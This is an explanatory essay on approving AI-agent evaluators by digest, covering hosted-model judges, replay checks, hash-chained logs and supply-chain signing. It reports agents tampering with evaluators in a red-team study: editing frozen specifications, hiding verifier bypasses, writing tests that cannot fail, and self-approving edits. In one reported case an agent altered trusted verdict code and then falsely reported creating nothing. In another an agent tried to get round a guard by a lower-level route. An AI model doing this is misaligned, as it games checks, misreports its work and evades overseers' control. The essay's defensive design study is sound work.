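In the tree, a file containing only h1 followed by h2 could have the same digest as h12, so someone might pass off two files as one. Designers prevent this by adding one marker before hashing a file and a different one before hashing a pair. Each file's digest should also cover its name, so that nobody can swap the contents of two files unnoticed.

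For a few dozen files, a flat manifest is simpler and protects just as well. Neither structure helps the company decide which files to include.

### How direnv handles files that load other files

Programmers use direnv to load a project's settings whenever they enter its folder. The settings come from a script named .envrc, which can run any command, so direnv blocks a new .envrc until the user approves it. Without this block, according to direnv's *unclutter your .profile*, a downloaded project could wipe the user's hard drive as soon as the user entered its folder.

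direnv's approval of an .envrc file normally depends on the file's content. But its configuration guide says users can mark whole folders as trusted, and direnv then loads any .envrc there "regardless of contents". The guide warns that anyone who can write to such a folder can run whatever they like on the user's computer.

An .envrc can also load other files, and the approval does not always cover them. According to the manual for direnv's built-in functions (direnv, 2019), a file loaded by any of three loading commands "is not checked by the security framework". If a user approved a one-line .envrc that loaded a second file with one of these commands, later edits to the second file would take effect without a new approval.

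The manual also describes two ways to close this gap. An .envrc that loads a script from a web address must contain the script's digest, so approving the .envrc also fixes the bytes of the downloaded script, by the same principle as a Merkle tree. For local files, versions 2.38.0 and later have a require_allowed command that adds listed files to the approval. The tool asks for approval again if a listed file is edited or removed, or if one that was missing appears.

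Another command, watch_file, makes the tool reload the settings when a file changes, but it doesn't add the file to the approval. A grading system that reloads its rubric after every edit would likewise use the new rubric without review.

With require_allowed, the author of the .envrc still has to remember which files to list. A company that copied this design for evaluators would need to review the list as carefully as the script, especially if an AI agent wrote both.

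### From function bodies to whole files

Philipp found that even part of a file can be the wrong thing to hash. His proof checkers finish by calling a short function that prints the verdict. No proof covers what this function prints, so his trust manifest listed it as trusted, but at first without a digest. In a test of his safeguards, a deliberately planted defect changed the function so that it could print the wrong verdict, and the defective checker passed every test.

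He then hashed the function's body, the lines that run when other code calls it. This seemed sufficient because those lines do the printing. An outside reviewer found two more variants that passed the check, both of which left the hashed lines unchanged. The digest didn't cover the function's helpers, the smaller functions it calls, or its contract, the conditions under which other code may call it, and what a function does depends on these too.

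Philipp now hashes each file of trusted printing code as a whole, including the contracts and helpers. To reduce what the verdict depends on, he also made his tools reject any code outside these files that would issue a verdict, and made the checkers start without settings from the machine they run on. For the option that switches off assertions, the company could either include it in the digest or start the script in a way that ignores it, so that it doesn't need to be hashed.

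After these changes, his tools stopped all three variants. He points out that he designed the fixes for these variants, so passing the same test again doesn't show that they would stop a new one. His tools also don't follow code that other programs generate while building the software. This is one system, described in a preprint by its only author, so it can't show how often partial digests fail elsewhere. It does show why they can fail, since a reviewer can read and understand a function without ever opening the other code its behaviour depends on.

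### Language models as judges

Part of each billing mark comes from a language model that compares the repair with the rubric. Its answer depends on the whole prompt, which contains the script's instructions, the rubric and the repair. It also depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and on sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.

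If the script contains the instructions and the sampling settings, D1 covers them. But if the script doesn't set a temperature, the software that runs the model uses its default, which may change in a new release. The script should therefore set every value, including the ones that seem obvious.

When the company runs the model on its own machines, the weights are ordinary files. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Hashing it at one gigabyte per second takes a little over two minutes, and the checker needs to do this only when it loads the model. The digest should also cover the software that runs the model, because a small difference in its arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

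A hosted model runs on a provider's computers. The company only sends and receives text, so it has no weights to hash. It knows only the provider, the model's name and perhaps a version, and the provider could change the model without changing any of these.

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes certificates that bind an AI agent to its model and tools. For a tool with public source code, the certificate covers a digest of the code. For a closed tool, it covers a digest of the public description (name, version and request format). For the model, it contains only the provider, name and version. Before the agent can access anything sensitive, a verifier recomputes the digest of the tool list and refuses access if it has changed.

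These certificates would reveal the change if an engineer switched the billing judge to a cheaper model with another name. In one of Zhou's tests, the check caught an agent using a different Claude model from the one named in its certificate. If the provider altered the model but kept its name and version, the certificate would still match. Zhou acknowledges this limit for closed models and tools.

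The certificate also leaves out the agent's memories and conversation history, so that it stays valid from one task to the next. This makes sense for an agent, but if the billing judge remembered earlier repairs, those memories could change its next mark. The company would have to clear them before each repair or include them in the digest.

### What replay checks can replace

Zhou adds replay checks to detect changes that the certificate misses. A verifier runs the declared model on an input that the agent has already handled and compares the new output with the original. Differences beyond a set threshold suggest that another model produced the original.

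Suppose the suspect model's output would fail this comparison on a fraction p of all inputs. The probability that it passes n randomly chosen checks is (1 − p)^n. If a value of p would make n passes in a row less than 1% likely, the verifier can rule it out with 99% confidence. The largest value that remains is

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

After passing 50 checks, the model could still fail on up to about 9% of inputs. The limit is 2.3% after 200 checks and 0.9% after 500. A company that grades 1,000 repairs a month could therefore see all 200 checks pass and still expect up to 23 answers a month that differ beyond the threshold. These limits also hold only if the checks resemble the real work, because a model that behaves differently only on a rare kind of repair could pass every check.

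For a hosted judge, the company should also save the judge's answers to a fixed set of repairs on the day of approval, and compare later answers with those. Zhou's verifier instead gets a fresh answer from the declared model, because Zhou's main concern is an agent that secretly runs a different model from the one it declared. If the provider has changed the declared model for everyone, both answers come from the new version and will probably agree.

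Even an unchanged model may respond differently to the same prompt. Zhou sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models from seven providers, with the temperature at zero to remove deliberate randomness, and measured similarity as the share of positions at which two outputs had the same character. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against its own earlier outputs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617, and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Outputs from different models scored 0.114 on average, so this measure barely distinguishes an unchanged Kimi K2.5 from a replacement.

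Even at the threshold Zhou found best for separating the same model from a different one, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43%, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The recommended threshold for prose is even lower, at 0.10. Zhou writes that the average score between different models is well below this threshold, but that average is 0.114, so an average pair of outputs from different models would pass. The preprint also reports 5,400 requests, although nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would take 9,000.

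The method did better in an experiment with three small open models. Zhou retrained them to contain hidden faults, and the checks detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration. The alterations were easy to detect because they also changed the models' ordinary answers. Zhou expects that subtler alterations could be harder to catch.

The billing company would do better to compare the judge's marks than its explanations, which are prose. If the judge gave a sample repair an 8 in March and gives it a 5 in June, something relevant has changed, even if the explanations are worded similarly. Matching marks wouldn't prove that the model is the same, though. And by the time the comparison reveals a change, the judge may already have graded real repairs, whereas a digest check would have blocked the changed model before its first verdict.

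Stronger evidence would have to come from the provider. Zhou mentions special processors that can certify which program they ran, but this isn't available for most hosted models. Until it is, the company should state in its approval record for a hosted judge that the approval covers only a name and a version, and it has good reason to keep such a judge at the advisory level.

### The same data in different bytes

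A wider digest will include more settings files, and programs often rewrite these without changing what they mean. Two files might contain the following lines of JSON, a common text format for structured data:

`{"currency": "USD", "pass_mark": 8}`

`{"pass_mark":8,"currency":"USD"}`

Most programs would get the same settings from both lines, but the digests differ. A canonical form avoids this by defining one byte sequence for all equivalent versions of the data. The checker converts the file to this form and hashes the result. RFC 8785 defines a canonical form for JSON, with no optional spaces, sorted names and one way to write each number. Zhou's certificates use a similar method for tool lists. The software sorts the list, writes it in CBOR, a compact binary format, and hashes it with SHA-256. This takes about 52 microseconds for 100 tools.

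A canonical form suits data whose layout has no effect. A Python script should keep its exact bytes, because indentation determines which lines belong together. The rubric should too, because a language model may respond differently if a line break moves.

The conversion can hide a real difference if the checker and the evaluator interpret the file differently. Suppose a settings file lists the pass mark twice, first as 8 and then as 7. The checker's software might keep the first value and the grading script the last. The canonical form would then contain 8 and match the approved digest, while the script accepted repairs that scored 7. The checker can prevent this by rejecting any file with repeated names. It can also give the script the canonical bytes it has just hashed instead of the original file.

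### The same bytes with different meanings

Two programs can interpret the same bytes differently. Philipp found that drat-trim, a widely used proof checker, reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it reads −010 as −8, while his own checkers read it as −10. As a result, drat-trim accepted a proof that it should have rejected. If the billing company's pass-mark file contained 010, one program might use a pass mark of 8 and another 10, and the digest would match in both cases.

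Philipp's own system once had a similar fault. One program checked that a logical problem correctly stated what needed proving, and another checked the proof. A reviewer wrote a problem containing a symbol that the two programs split up differently. Both programs approved it, although each had in effect read a different problem. Philipp corrected the first program, then tested both on a million random inputs and a million altered ones, and they read every input the same way.

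Sundance is a new solver that looks for contradictions among logical statements. When it finds one, it writes a proof that another program can check. Its input format lets a user add a statement temporarily and withdraw it later. Philipp gave it a file with commands to assume x = 1, withdraw that assumption, assume x = 2, and check whether the remaining statements could all be true. They could, since only x = 2 was left. But Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction between x = 1 and x = 2, and wrote a proof of it.

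The proof was valid and Philipp's verified checker accepted it, but it was a proof of the wrong problem. A digest of the input file would not have caught this, because nobody had altered the file. He concludes that a checker must read the original input, including commands such as withdrawals, and accept a proof only if it relies on statements that are still in force. His checkers for this kind of input do this. Sundance's maintainers plan to fix the fault.

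The billing company could make the same mistake if its grading script and its release system interpreted a project's build instructions differently. The script might then correctly judge one version of the program while customers receive another. Each verdict record includes a digest of the repair, which prevents this if the script computes the digest from the finished program it tested and the release system accepts only a program with that digest.

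### How wide to make the digest

A digest that covers more items leaves fewer changes undetected, but it also becomes invalid more often. If the items change separately, the number of invalidations per year is roughly the sum of their yearly changes.

Suppose the company edits the grading script twice a year, the rubric four times and the pass mark once. A digest of these three files becomes invalid about seven times a year. If the digest also covers the sample invoices, which change every month, a runtime with four releases a year, and 40 libraries with three releases each, the total rises to 143, or nearly three a week. If the changes come at random times, the chance that an approval stays valid through a given week falls from 87% to 6%.

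The libraries account for 120 of those invalidations. Leaving them out of the digest would cut the total to 23, but then the company would not detect a new library version that ignores one-cent errors. It could instead rewrite the script to use only ten libraries and include them all in the digest. That would cut the total to 53, about one a week, and leave fewer outside changes that could affect a verdict.

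## Who checks the digest, and who can change the record

If somebody lowers the billing evaluator's pass mark from 8 to 7, the digest of its files changes from D1 to D2. Nothing else happens until a program computes the new digest, compares it with the approval record and refuses to go on. The digest therefore protects the company only under these conditions:

- The comparison runs before every use of the evaluator, and a mismatch stops the run.
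- The comparison covers the very bytes that the machine then executes.
- The comparison reads a record that the coding agent can't change.

The company needs to compare the digest of the files the script uses against a record the agent can't change. Without a comparison, the pass mark of 7 takes effect. If the comparison covers another copy of the files, it can succeed on a copy with a pass mark of 8 while the script uses 7. If the agent can change the record, it can add an entry for D2, and the comparison succeeds. A stronger hash function wouldn't help in any of these cases, because none of them involves two files with the same digest.

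### A check that nobody had to run

Philipp's system had a good check, but nothing enforced its use. The system relies on Verus, a tool that verifies programs by translating them into logical queries for a solver. Because the translation can go wrong, his agents built a validator that recomputes its last step and compares the result with the query Verus sent. Philipp tried 39 attacks on this step, and the validator stopped them all. However, the agents ran the validator only because their instructions told them to, and they had left out one of the three main checkers.

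The coordinating agent found the gap by searching for every place where the system started the validator. The project's main version now rejects any change to a checker unless a validation report for that exact version of the checker shows that every query passed. The omitted checker now passes too, after a repair to part of the validator.

The billing company should likewise compare digests at the point where repairs enter the product. If its release system accepts a repair only with a verdict from an approved evaluator, nobody can skip the comparison by forgetting it. A coding agent that is only told to check the digest first could still skip the check.

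A check can also run without comparing anything. One of Philipp's agents wrote a loop to compare files but gave it the wrong file names, so it compared none and found no differences. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it examines is missing. In the worst case, an agent can pass such a check by deleting its own work. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, all in code they had released after review. A digest checker would have this fault if it approved an empty list of files. It should count the files it compares and refuse if the count differs from the number in the manifest.

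A correct refusal has no effect if the next program doesn't receive it. In Philipp's tests, two early readings seemed to show that a checker had accepted a false proof. The checker had reported a failure, but the measurement recorded the status of a later program in the same chain. In a release system, the same mistake would turn a refusal into an approval.

### Between the check and the use

Suppose the checker hashes the three billing files at 10:00, finds D1 and starts the grading script. The script runs the company's tests for two minutes before it opens the pass-mark file. If somebody changes the pass mark from 8 to 7 at 10:01, the script uses 7, although the approval was for 8. The log still shows a matching digest, because the checker correctly hashed the files as they were at 10:00. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

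The gap is especially dangerous when an evaluator runs the work it judges. The tests execute the repaired program, so code the agent wrote is running during those two minutes. If that code can write to the evaluator's folder, it can change the pass mark before the script reads it. Shortening the gap therefore doesn't remove the danger. Hashing the files again afterwards doesn't either, because somebody could change a file and restore it before the second check.

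The remedy is to execute the copy that the checker hashed:

1. The checker copies every file in the manifest to a new place that only the checker can write to.
2. It hashes the copies and looks up the digest.
3. If the digest matches a valid record, it runs the script from those copies and gives the script no permission to change them.

The checker has to make the copies before it hashes anything. If it hashes the originals and copies them afterwards, somebody can change a file in between. The script must also read the rubric and the pass mark from the copies. If the script contains the full path of the original pass-mark file, it will read that file instead of the checked copy.

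Making an extra copy of a judge model with 140 gigabytes of weights takes a lot of time and disk space. The checker can instead hash each block of the file as it loads that block into memory, and let the model start only if the final digest matches. The machine then reads the file once, and the bytes in memory are the ones it hashed.

Philipp's system applies the same remedy to text. His validator writes out the exact query it validated, and the proof checkers then work on that output. This stops anyone from validating one query and certifying another.

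A system can also prevent changes while the evaluator runs. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon for running AI agents. The software divides the work of building a program between a writer, a gate and an executor. The writer edits the files but can't run them. The gate approves exact bytes by their hash. The executor runs only the approved bytes, can't alter them, and writes its results to a fresh folder. In one arrangement, an agent builds a program and a second agent receives it by digest and runs it.

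Eisenach and colleagues plan an extension to limit leaks of private data. It would check a file's digest when an agent reads the file, using the bytes present at that moment. They argue that this leaves no gap between check and use, but they haven't built it. The argument holds only if the agent receives the same bytes that went into the digest, without a second read.

### An agent that can approve its own edit

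Operating systems usually decide who may write to a file based on the user account. Philipp's guards ran under the same account as the agents they guarded, so the operating system treated them alike. He notes that if an agent found an unguarded way to write to a protected file, it could also update the file's stored hash, and the comparison would then succeed. He leaves a proper separation, with restricted accounts and signing keys held elsewhere, to future work.

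In the billing example, the agent would change the 8 to a 7, compute D2 and put D2 in the approval record. The lookup rule would then work as designed and return the automatic level. A signature on the record prevents this only if the agent can't use the reviewer's private key or change the list of public keys that the checker trusts. If the agent can edit the checker, it doesn't need to change the record.

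The company could hash the checker and the key list as well, but those digests would need their own record and another program to compare them. This regress ends only at something the agent has no permission to write, such as files under another account or on another machine.

An agent can defeat the comparison without changing the record if it supplies the value to be compared. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation, and an audit of their own software found three cases. In one, the system's record of which check had run came from the check itself. The billing company would make this mistake if its checker got the digest from the grading script, since an edited script could return D1. The checker has to compute the digest from the script's bytes. It should also write the digest into each verdict record itself, because an edited script could otherwise attribute its verdicts to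 the approved version.

### Detecting an edit and preventing one

Comparing digests detects an edit after somebody has made it. File permissions prevent the edit. The company needs both, for different files.

Detection works however the edit was made, whereas a guard that blocks edits by recognising particular tools has to anticipate every tool. Philipp's original guard blocked changes to a frozen specification through the agents' file-editing tools, but the agents could make the same changes from the command line.

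The disadvantage is that the evaluator stops working until somebody restores the file or approves the new version. If an agent kept editing the rubric, none of its bad repairs would be accepted, but people would have to read every repair themselves. Preventing the edits would avoid this.

Detecting changes to the evaluator's own files is usually enough, and engineers need to edit those files anyway. The system needs to prevent changes to the record, the key list and the checker, because the comparison relies on them and nothing checks them.

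In L3M, an agent may edit build instructions freely, but only a human can approve them. The approval is a hash of the instructions, the files they literally include and the scripts they call, and L3M stores it where no agent session can write. After any edit, L3M won't run the instructions until a human approves them again. It also accepts no extra settings from the model when it runs them, so the agent can't alter the outcome that way. A file chosen only at run time would seem to fall outside the hash, so the approver still has to think about dependencies.

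### Philipp's attacks on his own safeguards

Philipp also ran a red-team study, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. He wanted to know which of his safeguards would stop someone trying to get a passing verdict for a false claim.

At first he told AI agents to deceive the checks by any means they could find. The agents' safety guardrails blocked or halted the task. Before the halt, one agent had altered the trusted function that prints the verdict, but it claimed in its final report that it had created nothing.

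He then switched to a fixed catalogue of planted defects, one for each attack variant, and put each defect through the real safeguards. He used evidence from outside the component under attack to establish that the attack's claim was false. For instance, a separate solver confirmed that each formula with a false proof of contradiction had a solution. All attacks ran in an isolated area, and he checked that each run left the installed programs, the main version of the project and the frozen specifications unchanged, bit for bit.

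| Planted defect | Tried | Accepted before the fixes | Accepted after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof given to a verified checker | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Attack on the translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden bypass of the verifier | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can't fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the trusted code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

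The proof checker and the translation validator stopped all 44 attacks aimed at them. The rules and tools around them accepted 14 of the other 17. Philipp expected some difference. The checkers have soundness proofs, whereas the surrounding tools are ordinary code that the same agents wrote and tested less rigorously.

The edits to frozen specifications matter most here because a frozen specification serves the same purpose as the billing rubric. Two of the three edits got past the guard, and after that only an agent that reviewed changes before merging might have noticed them. The guard now recognises more ways of writing to a file, but Philipp says it still misses some. Comparing the specifications with digests stored out of the agents' reach would have caught both edits, whichever tool made them.

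The other gaps had similar causes. The tool that looked for hidden bypasses read only certain file types, one line at a time, so it missed a bypass in another file type and one that ran across two lines. No safeguard looked for tests that can't fail, such as an empty test or one that compares a file with itself. Changes to the trusted printing code also got through until the system froze whole files of it.

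The zeros in the last column are weak evidence about new attacks. The coordinating agent wrote most of the catalogue, and the fixes target the attacks in it. Almost all his agents also used the same Claude model, so the agent that planned the attacks may have had the same blind spots as the agents that built the safeguards.

Bhardwaj and colleagues showed how misleading such a zero can be. Their repaired checks accepted none of 209 destructive changes to the agents' work. They then tried changes of a new kind without altering the checks, which wrongly accepted 23.3% of them. That rate can't be applied to Philipp's checks, but it shows that a system can stop every attack in an old set and still miss many new ones.

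The shared account limits the result further. Philipp says that his tools stopped the attacks he tried but wouldn't stop an agent that deliberately disabled them. The study covers only one system. He also described backdoors that a specification permits, which comparing digests wouldn't reveal, but he didn't build any.

An accident during the study is good evidence for separate authority. A guard refused to delete some leftover material from an attack. The coordinating agent, which had a legitimate reason to clean up, tried a lower-level method that the guard didn't cover. The permission system of the software running the agent blocked the attempt. Philipp concludes that guards should control effects, such as a change to a file, and not just the names of commands.

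### Giving the evaluator to someone else

Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent in L3M that tries to improve L3M itself could raise its score by changing the evaluator, weakening a theorem or adding an assumption. The build fails if a change breaks one of L3M's theorems, but not if the change rewrites the theorem. They want someone other than the agent to hold the specification and evaluation criteria and to judge every new version against them.

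In L3M this means putting the criteria under a separate grant. A grant lists what an agent may read, write and run. A human writes the first grant, and an agent can pass on no more authority than it has. L3M comes with machine-checked proofs of several such rules, including one that no agent can issue a grant to itself. These proofs cover individual checks, and Eisenach and colleagues argue, but haven't proved, that the checks also work together. They propose holding the evaluation criteria under a separate grant but report no experiment with it.

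The separation also depends on which permissions people leave out of the grant. L3M's most powerful permission gives an agent an unrestricted command line, from which it could change its own grant and the ledger of all grants. Only a review of the command could then stop it. Philipp's shared account has much the same weakness, but in L3M the weakness exists only if a human grants that permission.

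Eisenach and colleagues measured how much less useful work a model completes without a command line. They gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 37 tasks and three attempts at each. In L3M, it solved 41.7% of them with a command line and 27.0% with only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. The loss might be smaller in a better system, since L3M was an untuned first version. Claude Code, an established system, solved 59.5% with all permission checks off. The experiment included no attempts to tamper with an evaluator.

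In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite almost everything except the evaluator. The agents look for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software can check them. Over 15 generations, they changed their own prompts, tools and working methods. The code that checks proofs and calculates scores stayed in a fixed runtime outside the workspace the agents could edit.

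When an agent returns a proof, the runtime ignores the agent's claim of success, joins the proof to the original problem statement, and checks the result again. It rejects a proof that tries to introduce another theorem or leaves a step unproved. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the workspace. The runtime reverts or rejects any change it detects to its own files and records the attempt, so an agent that damages its tools spoils only its own work.

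Li and colleagues measured how well the agents proved theorems. In a single run, the share solved in a separate set of 244 problems rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% for the best later one. They didn't plant attacks on the runtime, so its resistance to tampering is a claim about the design that they haven't tested against an attacker. At least one restriction was active, though. One agent added a tool for looking up theorems that tried to start another program, which the runtime forbids. Nearly all the agent's tasks crashed, and its score fell back to that of the first agent.

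The billing company could copy this arrangement by keeping the evaluator on a machine that the coding agent can't write to. The agent would submit a repair, and that machine would run the approved tests and ignore any marks submitted with the repair. The repaired program would still need to run in isolation on that machine, since the agent wrote it.

### Who benefits from a pinned evaluator

In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) use a digest when one agent wants to evaluate another. They examine skill files, which tell an agent how to perform a task. Suppose agent A wants to know whether recent edits have made agent B more inclined to seek out sensitive data. B doesn't want to hand over its files, and A doesn't want to take B's word.

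A trusted server sends B a program identified by its digest. B runs the program on the old and new versions of its files. The program turns the difference between them into a list of numbers, which B sends to the server. The server calculates the score and passes it to A. B can't simply report a good score, because the scoring formula stays on the server.

The digest mainly protects B here, because it stops A from choosing the code that B runs. Code chosen by A might copy B's private files. The digest does much less for A, because B controls the machine that runs the program. The program that the server sent is known, but the digest doesn't prove that B ran it or that the numbers came from B's real files. Leshin and colleagues intend the system for agents that already cooperate, and they exclude opponents that submit fake files or withhold real ones. They suggest authenticating the program's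 output as a future improvement.

They deployed the whole system with a single agent playing both A and B. Their main result is that in 91.2% of 68 test pairs, the scoring method correctly identified whether an edit made an agent more or less data-seeking. They tested the scorer's accuracy and didn't try to cheat the protocol.

In general, a digest protects whoever does the comparison on a machine they control. If the billing company sent its grading script to an outside contractor and accepted the contractor's marks, a correct digest in the contractor's report would prove very little, so the company would have to run the script itself.

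Separate write access also helps to interpret failures. If the grading script stops because it can't read a file, either the repair or the evaluator might be faulty, and the error message may be the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish the two by who owns the file. Their system declares in advance which files the agent may not change. If the unreadable file belongs to the agent's repair, the repair fails. If it is the rubric, the company should stop grading and call an engineer, since sending the repair back to the agent wouldn't help.

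### Logs that link their entries

Approvals, revocations and verdicts all need a log, and anyone who can change the log can change what the company believes. Bhardwaj and colleagues record each verdict in an append-only, hash-chained log. Their system marks a task as done only after an independent check has recorded a verdict there, regardless of what the agent reports about its own work. Someone can verify this later using only the run's folder.

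In a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the digest before it. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If somebody changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, digest h₄₀₀ and every later digest no longer match, because each depends on the one before. A reader who recomputes the chain finds the change.

But the hash function is public and the calculation needs no secret. Whoever changed entry 400 can recompute and replace every digest from h₄₀₀ to h₁₀₀₀, which takes 601 hash computations and far less than a second. The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so a reader who has only the log can't tell whether it is the original. The chain therefore reveals careless or partial changes, but not a complete rewrite by someone with access to the whole file.

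Someone can change or delete the last entry without altering any other. No later entry depends on it, so changing it requires only one new digest, and deleting it requires none because the first 999 entries still form a valid chain.

This matters because the newest entry may be a revocation. Suppose the company discovers that the grader has no euro tests and revokes D1 in entry 1,000. If somebody deletes that entry, D1 is still listed as approved in the remaining log, and the grader returns to the automatic level. A deleted revocation can let bad repairs through, unlike a deleted approval.

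If the logging program signs every digest with a secret key that the agent can't use, the agent can't rewrite the whole chain with valid signatures. Signatures on the entries don't reveal a deletion at the end of the log, though, because the remaining entries still have valid signatures.

An outside copy of the latest digest deals with both problems. If another machine has stored h₁₀₀₀, any log that omits entry 1,000 or changes anything up to that point will fail to reproduce it. With SHA-256, the copy takes 32 bytes however long the log is. It has to be stored where the agent can't write, or the agent could replace it along with the chain.

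Leshin and colleagues sketch such a copy for skill files. B would send digests of the old and new versions with each evaluation, and A would quote the most recent new-version digest in its next request. Because A keeps that digest, B couldn't later start from a different version without A noticing. B could still have submitted a fake file at the start. Leshin and colleagues leave the full specification to future work.

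Entries made since the last outside copy remain unprotected. If the billing company grades 1,000 repairs a month and copies the latest digest once a day, somebody could rewrite about 33 verdicts without contradicting any copy. Revocations are rare and urgent, so the company should copy the digest immediately after recording each revocation.

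## How approval by digest relates to software supply-chain signing

People who distribute software have faced a similar problem for decades. A program passes through many hands and machines between its authors and its users, a route known as the software supply chain, and somebody can tamper with it at any point. Distributors therefore publish signed claims about their files. The billing company can reuse much of this machinery, but it has to keep four questions apart:

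| Question about the grader | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which bytes are these? | Digest | Who made them, and whether they are any good |
| Who endorsed them? | Signature | What the signer checked |
| How did someone produce them? | Provenance, a record of the source code, the build machine and the components | Whether the source code was sound |
| Are they fit to judge billing repairs? | Approval record | Whether the reviewer was right |

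A grading script can have a valid signature and complete provenance and still never test a euro invoice. Metere similarly argues that a skill's signature shows that somebody endorsed it at some point, but not that it behaves as its manifest claims. He compares trusting a signed skill to assuming that a program contains no malware because an operating-system vendor signed it.

### Trusting a publisher or approving one version

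Suppose the company buys its grading script from a vendor. It could configure the checker to run any script that has a valid signature from the vendor's key. When the vendor releases a new version, the checker verifies the signature and the script keeps its automatic level, although nobody at the company has looked at the new version. The company gets every correction on the day of its release, along with every mistake and anything signed by someone who has stolen the vendor's key.

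Under the lookup rule, the new version has a new digest and no approval record, so it starts at the untrusted level. Corrections and sabotage both have to wait for a review. The two rules accept different sets of scripts:

publisher rule: every x that the vendor's key has signed

digest rule: every x for which H(x) = D1

A company that approves a vendor's signing key accepts everything the vendor signs with it, including files the vendor hasn't yet decided to sign. If the company approves a script's digest instead, it accepts only that script in practice, because no one could feasibly find another with the same digest.

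The company can also withdraw its approval of D1 and lose only that version, whereas if it stops trusting the vendor's key, it loses every version signed with that key, including the good ones.

A company can require both a vendor signature and an approved digest, as ETDI does for tools. The reviewer can then use the signature to check where a new version came from, and the company uses that version only if she approves it.

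### Moved labels in tj-actions/changed-files

An attack in March 2025 shows the difference between approving a label and approving a digest. Programmers who keep their projects on GitHub can run small shared programs, called actions, whenever the code changes. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the changed files. StepSecurity, a security firm, said that over 23,000 projects used it. A project can select an action by a version label, such as v44, or by the digest of one exact commit (a saved state of the code).

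On 14 and 15 March, an attacker moved the labels v1 through v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit, according to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. The new code printed projects' secrets, such as access keys, in their build logs. Anyone could read these logs if the project made them public (OSV, *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*). A project that used v44 ran the malicious code even if nobody had edited its settings.

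Projects that had already pinned a clean commit by its digest kept running that commit. OX Security, another security firm, notes that new commits to any branch or version don't affect an action pinned this way. The documentation of CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security faults, recommends pinning the full digest. It also says programmers should check that the commit comes from the action's own repository and not from a fork (a copy that someone else controls), because the digest alone doesn't show this.

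Git commits usually have SHA-1 digests, and according to CodeQL's documentation, an attacker would need a SHA-1 collision to replace a pinned commit. But if an honest programmer wrote the commit, the attacker would need a second preimage.

Fluid Attacks, a security firm, traced the attack to a stolen access token for the project's own bot account, so trusting the publisher's account would not have helped. Accepting only signed code might have worked if the thief had the token but not the signing key.

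Pinned code doesn't receive repairs automatically. When GitHub restored the repository on 15 March, the labels pointed to clean code again, so projects that used labels received the repair without changing anything. A project that had pinned the malicious commit the day before would have kept it until somebody changed the pin. The billing company would likewise keep a defective evaluator until somebody changed the approved digest.

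### The billing approval as an in-toto statement

The company doesn't need to invent a format for its approval. in-toto is a framework for making verifiable claims about how people produce software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with a subject (the files the claim concerns), a type of claim and the claim itself. The reviewer's approval could look like this, with descriptions in angle brackets in place of long values:

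```json
{
  "_type": "<identifier for version 1 statements>",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "billing-grader",
      "digest": {"sha256": "<D1>"}
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:evaluator-approval:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "reviewer": "<her name and role>",
    "use": "billing repairs",
    "trustLevel": "automatic",
    "approved": "2026-03-01",
    "expires": "2026-09-01",
    "evidence": {"sha256": "<digest of her notes>"}
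  }
}
```

The predicate is the claim, and the company chooses the predicate's fields. Her software then puts the statement in a signed envelope. The usual format is DSSE, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, which carries the statement's exact bytes, their type and one or more signatures.

Unlike the approval record described earlier, the signed statement has no status field. Nobody could update the status without signing the statement again, and an attacker could still put the old copy back. The company therefore has to publish withdrawals outside the statement.

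The specification matches subjects purely by digest and makes the name optional, which suits the lookup rule. Not every tool works this way. The schema in Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, which documents a tool called Macaron, identifies the subject by a package address and shows no digest. But in-toto's own Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has an error for a missing digest. A company that reuses an existing tool should check whether it requires a digest.

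The subject should be D1, the digest of the list of files, not three separate entries for the script, the rubric and the pass mark, because in-toto applies the claim to each entry separately. Suppose the reviewer has approved one evaluator with a strict rubric and a pass mark of 6, and another with a lenient rubric and a pass mark of 9. With separate entries, somebody could combine the lenient rubric with the pass mark of 6, and every file would have a valid approval even though nobody approved the combination. With D1 as the subject, the combination's digest would match no record.

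A subject can also have several digests made with different hash functions. Under in-toto's rules, two sets of digests match if they have at least one digest in common. If the approval contained both a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 digest, a hostile author could prepare two scripts with the same SHA-1 digest, and the checker might accept the wrong one even though the SHA-256 digests differed. The company should therefore put only SHA-256 digests in its approvals and make the checker ignore anything weaker.

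### Checking the statement

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for grading how well people protect software while they write and build it. SLSA's *Verification Summary Attestation* sets out steps for checking a related kind of statement. Adapted to the billing company, they are:

1. Verify the signature with a public key that the company installed in advance.
2. Recompute the evaluator's digest and compare it with the subject.
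3. Confirm that the type of claim is an evaluator approval.
4. Confirm that the key from step 1 belongs to the named reviewer.
5. Confirm that the approved use is billing repairs.
6. Confirm that the approval is in date and grants the required trust level.

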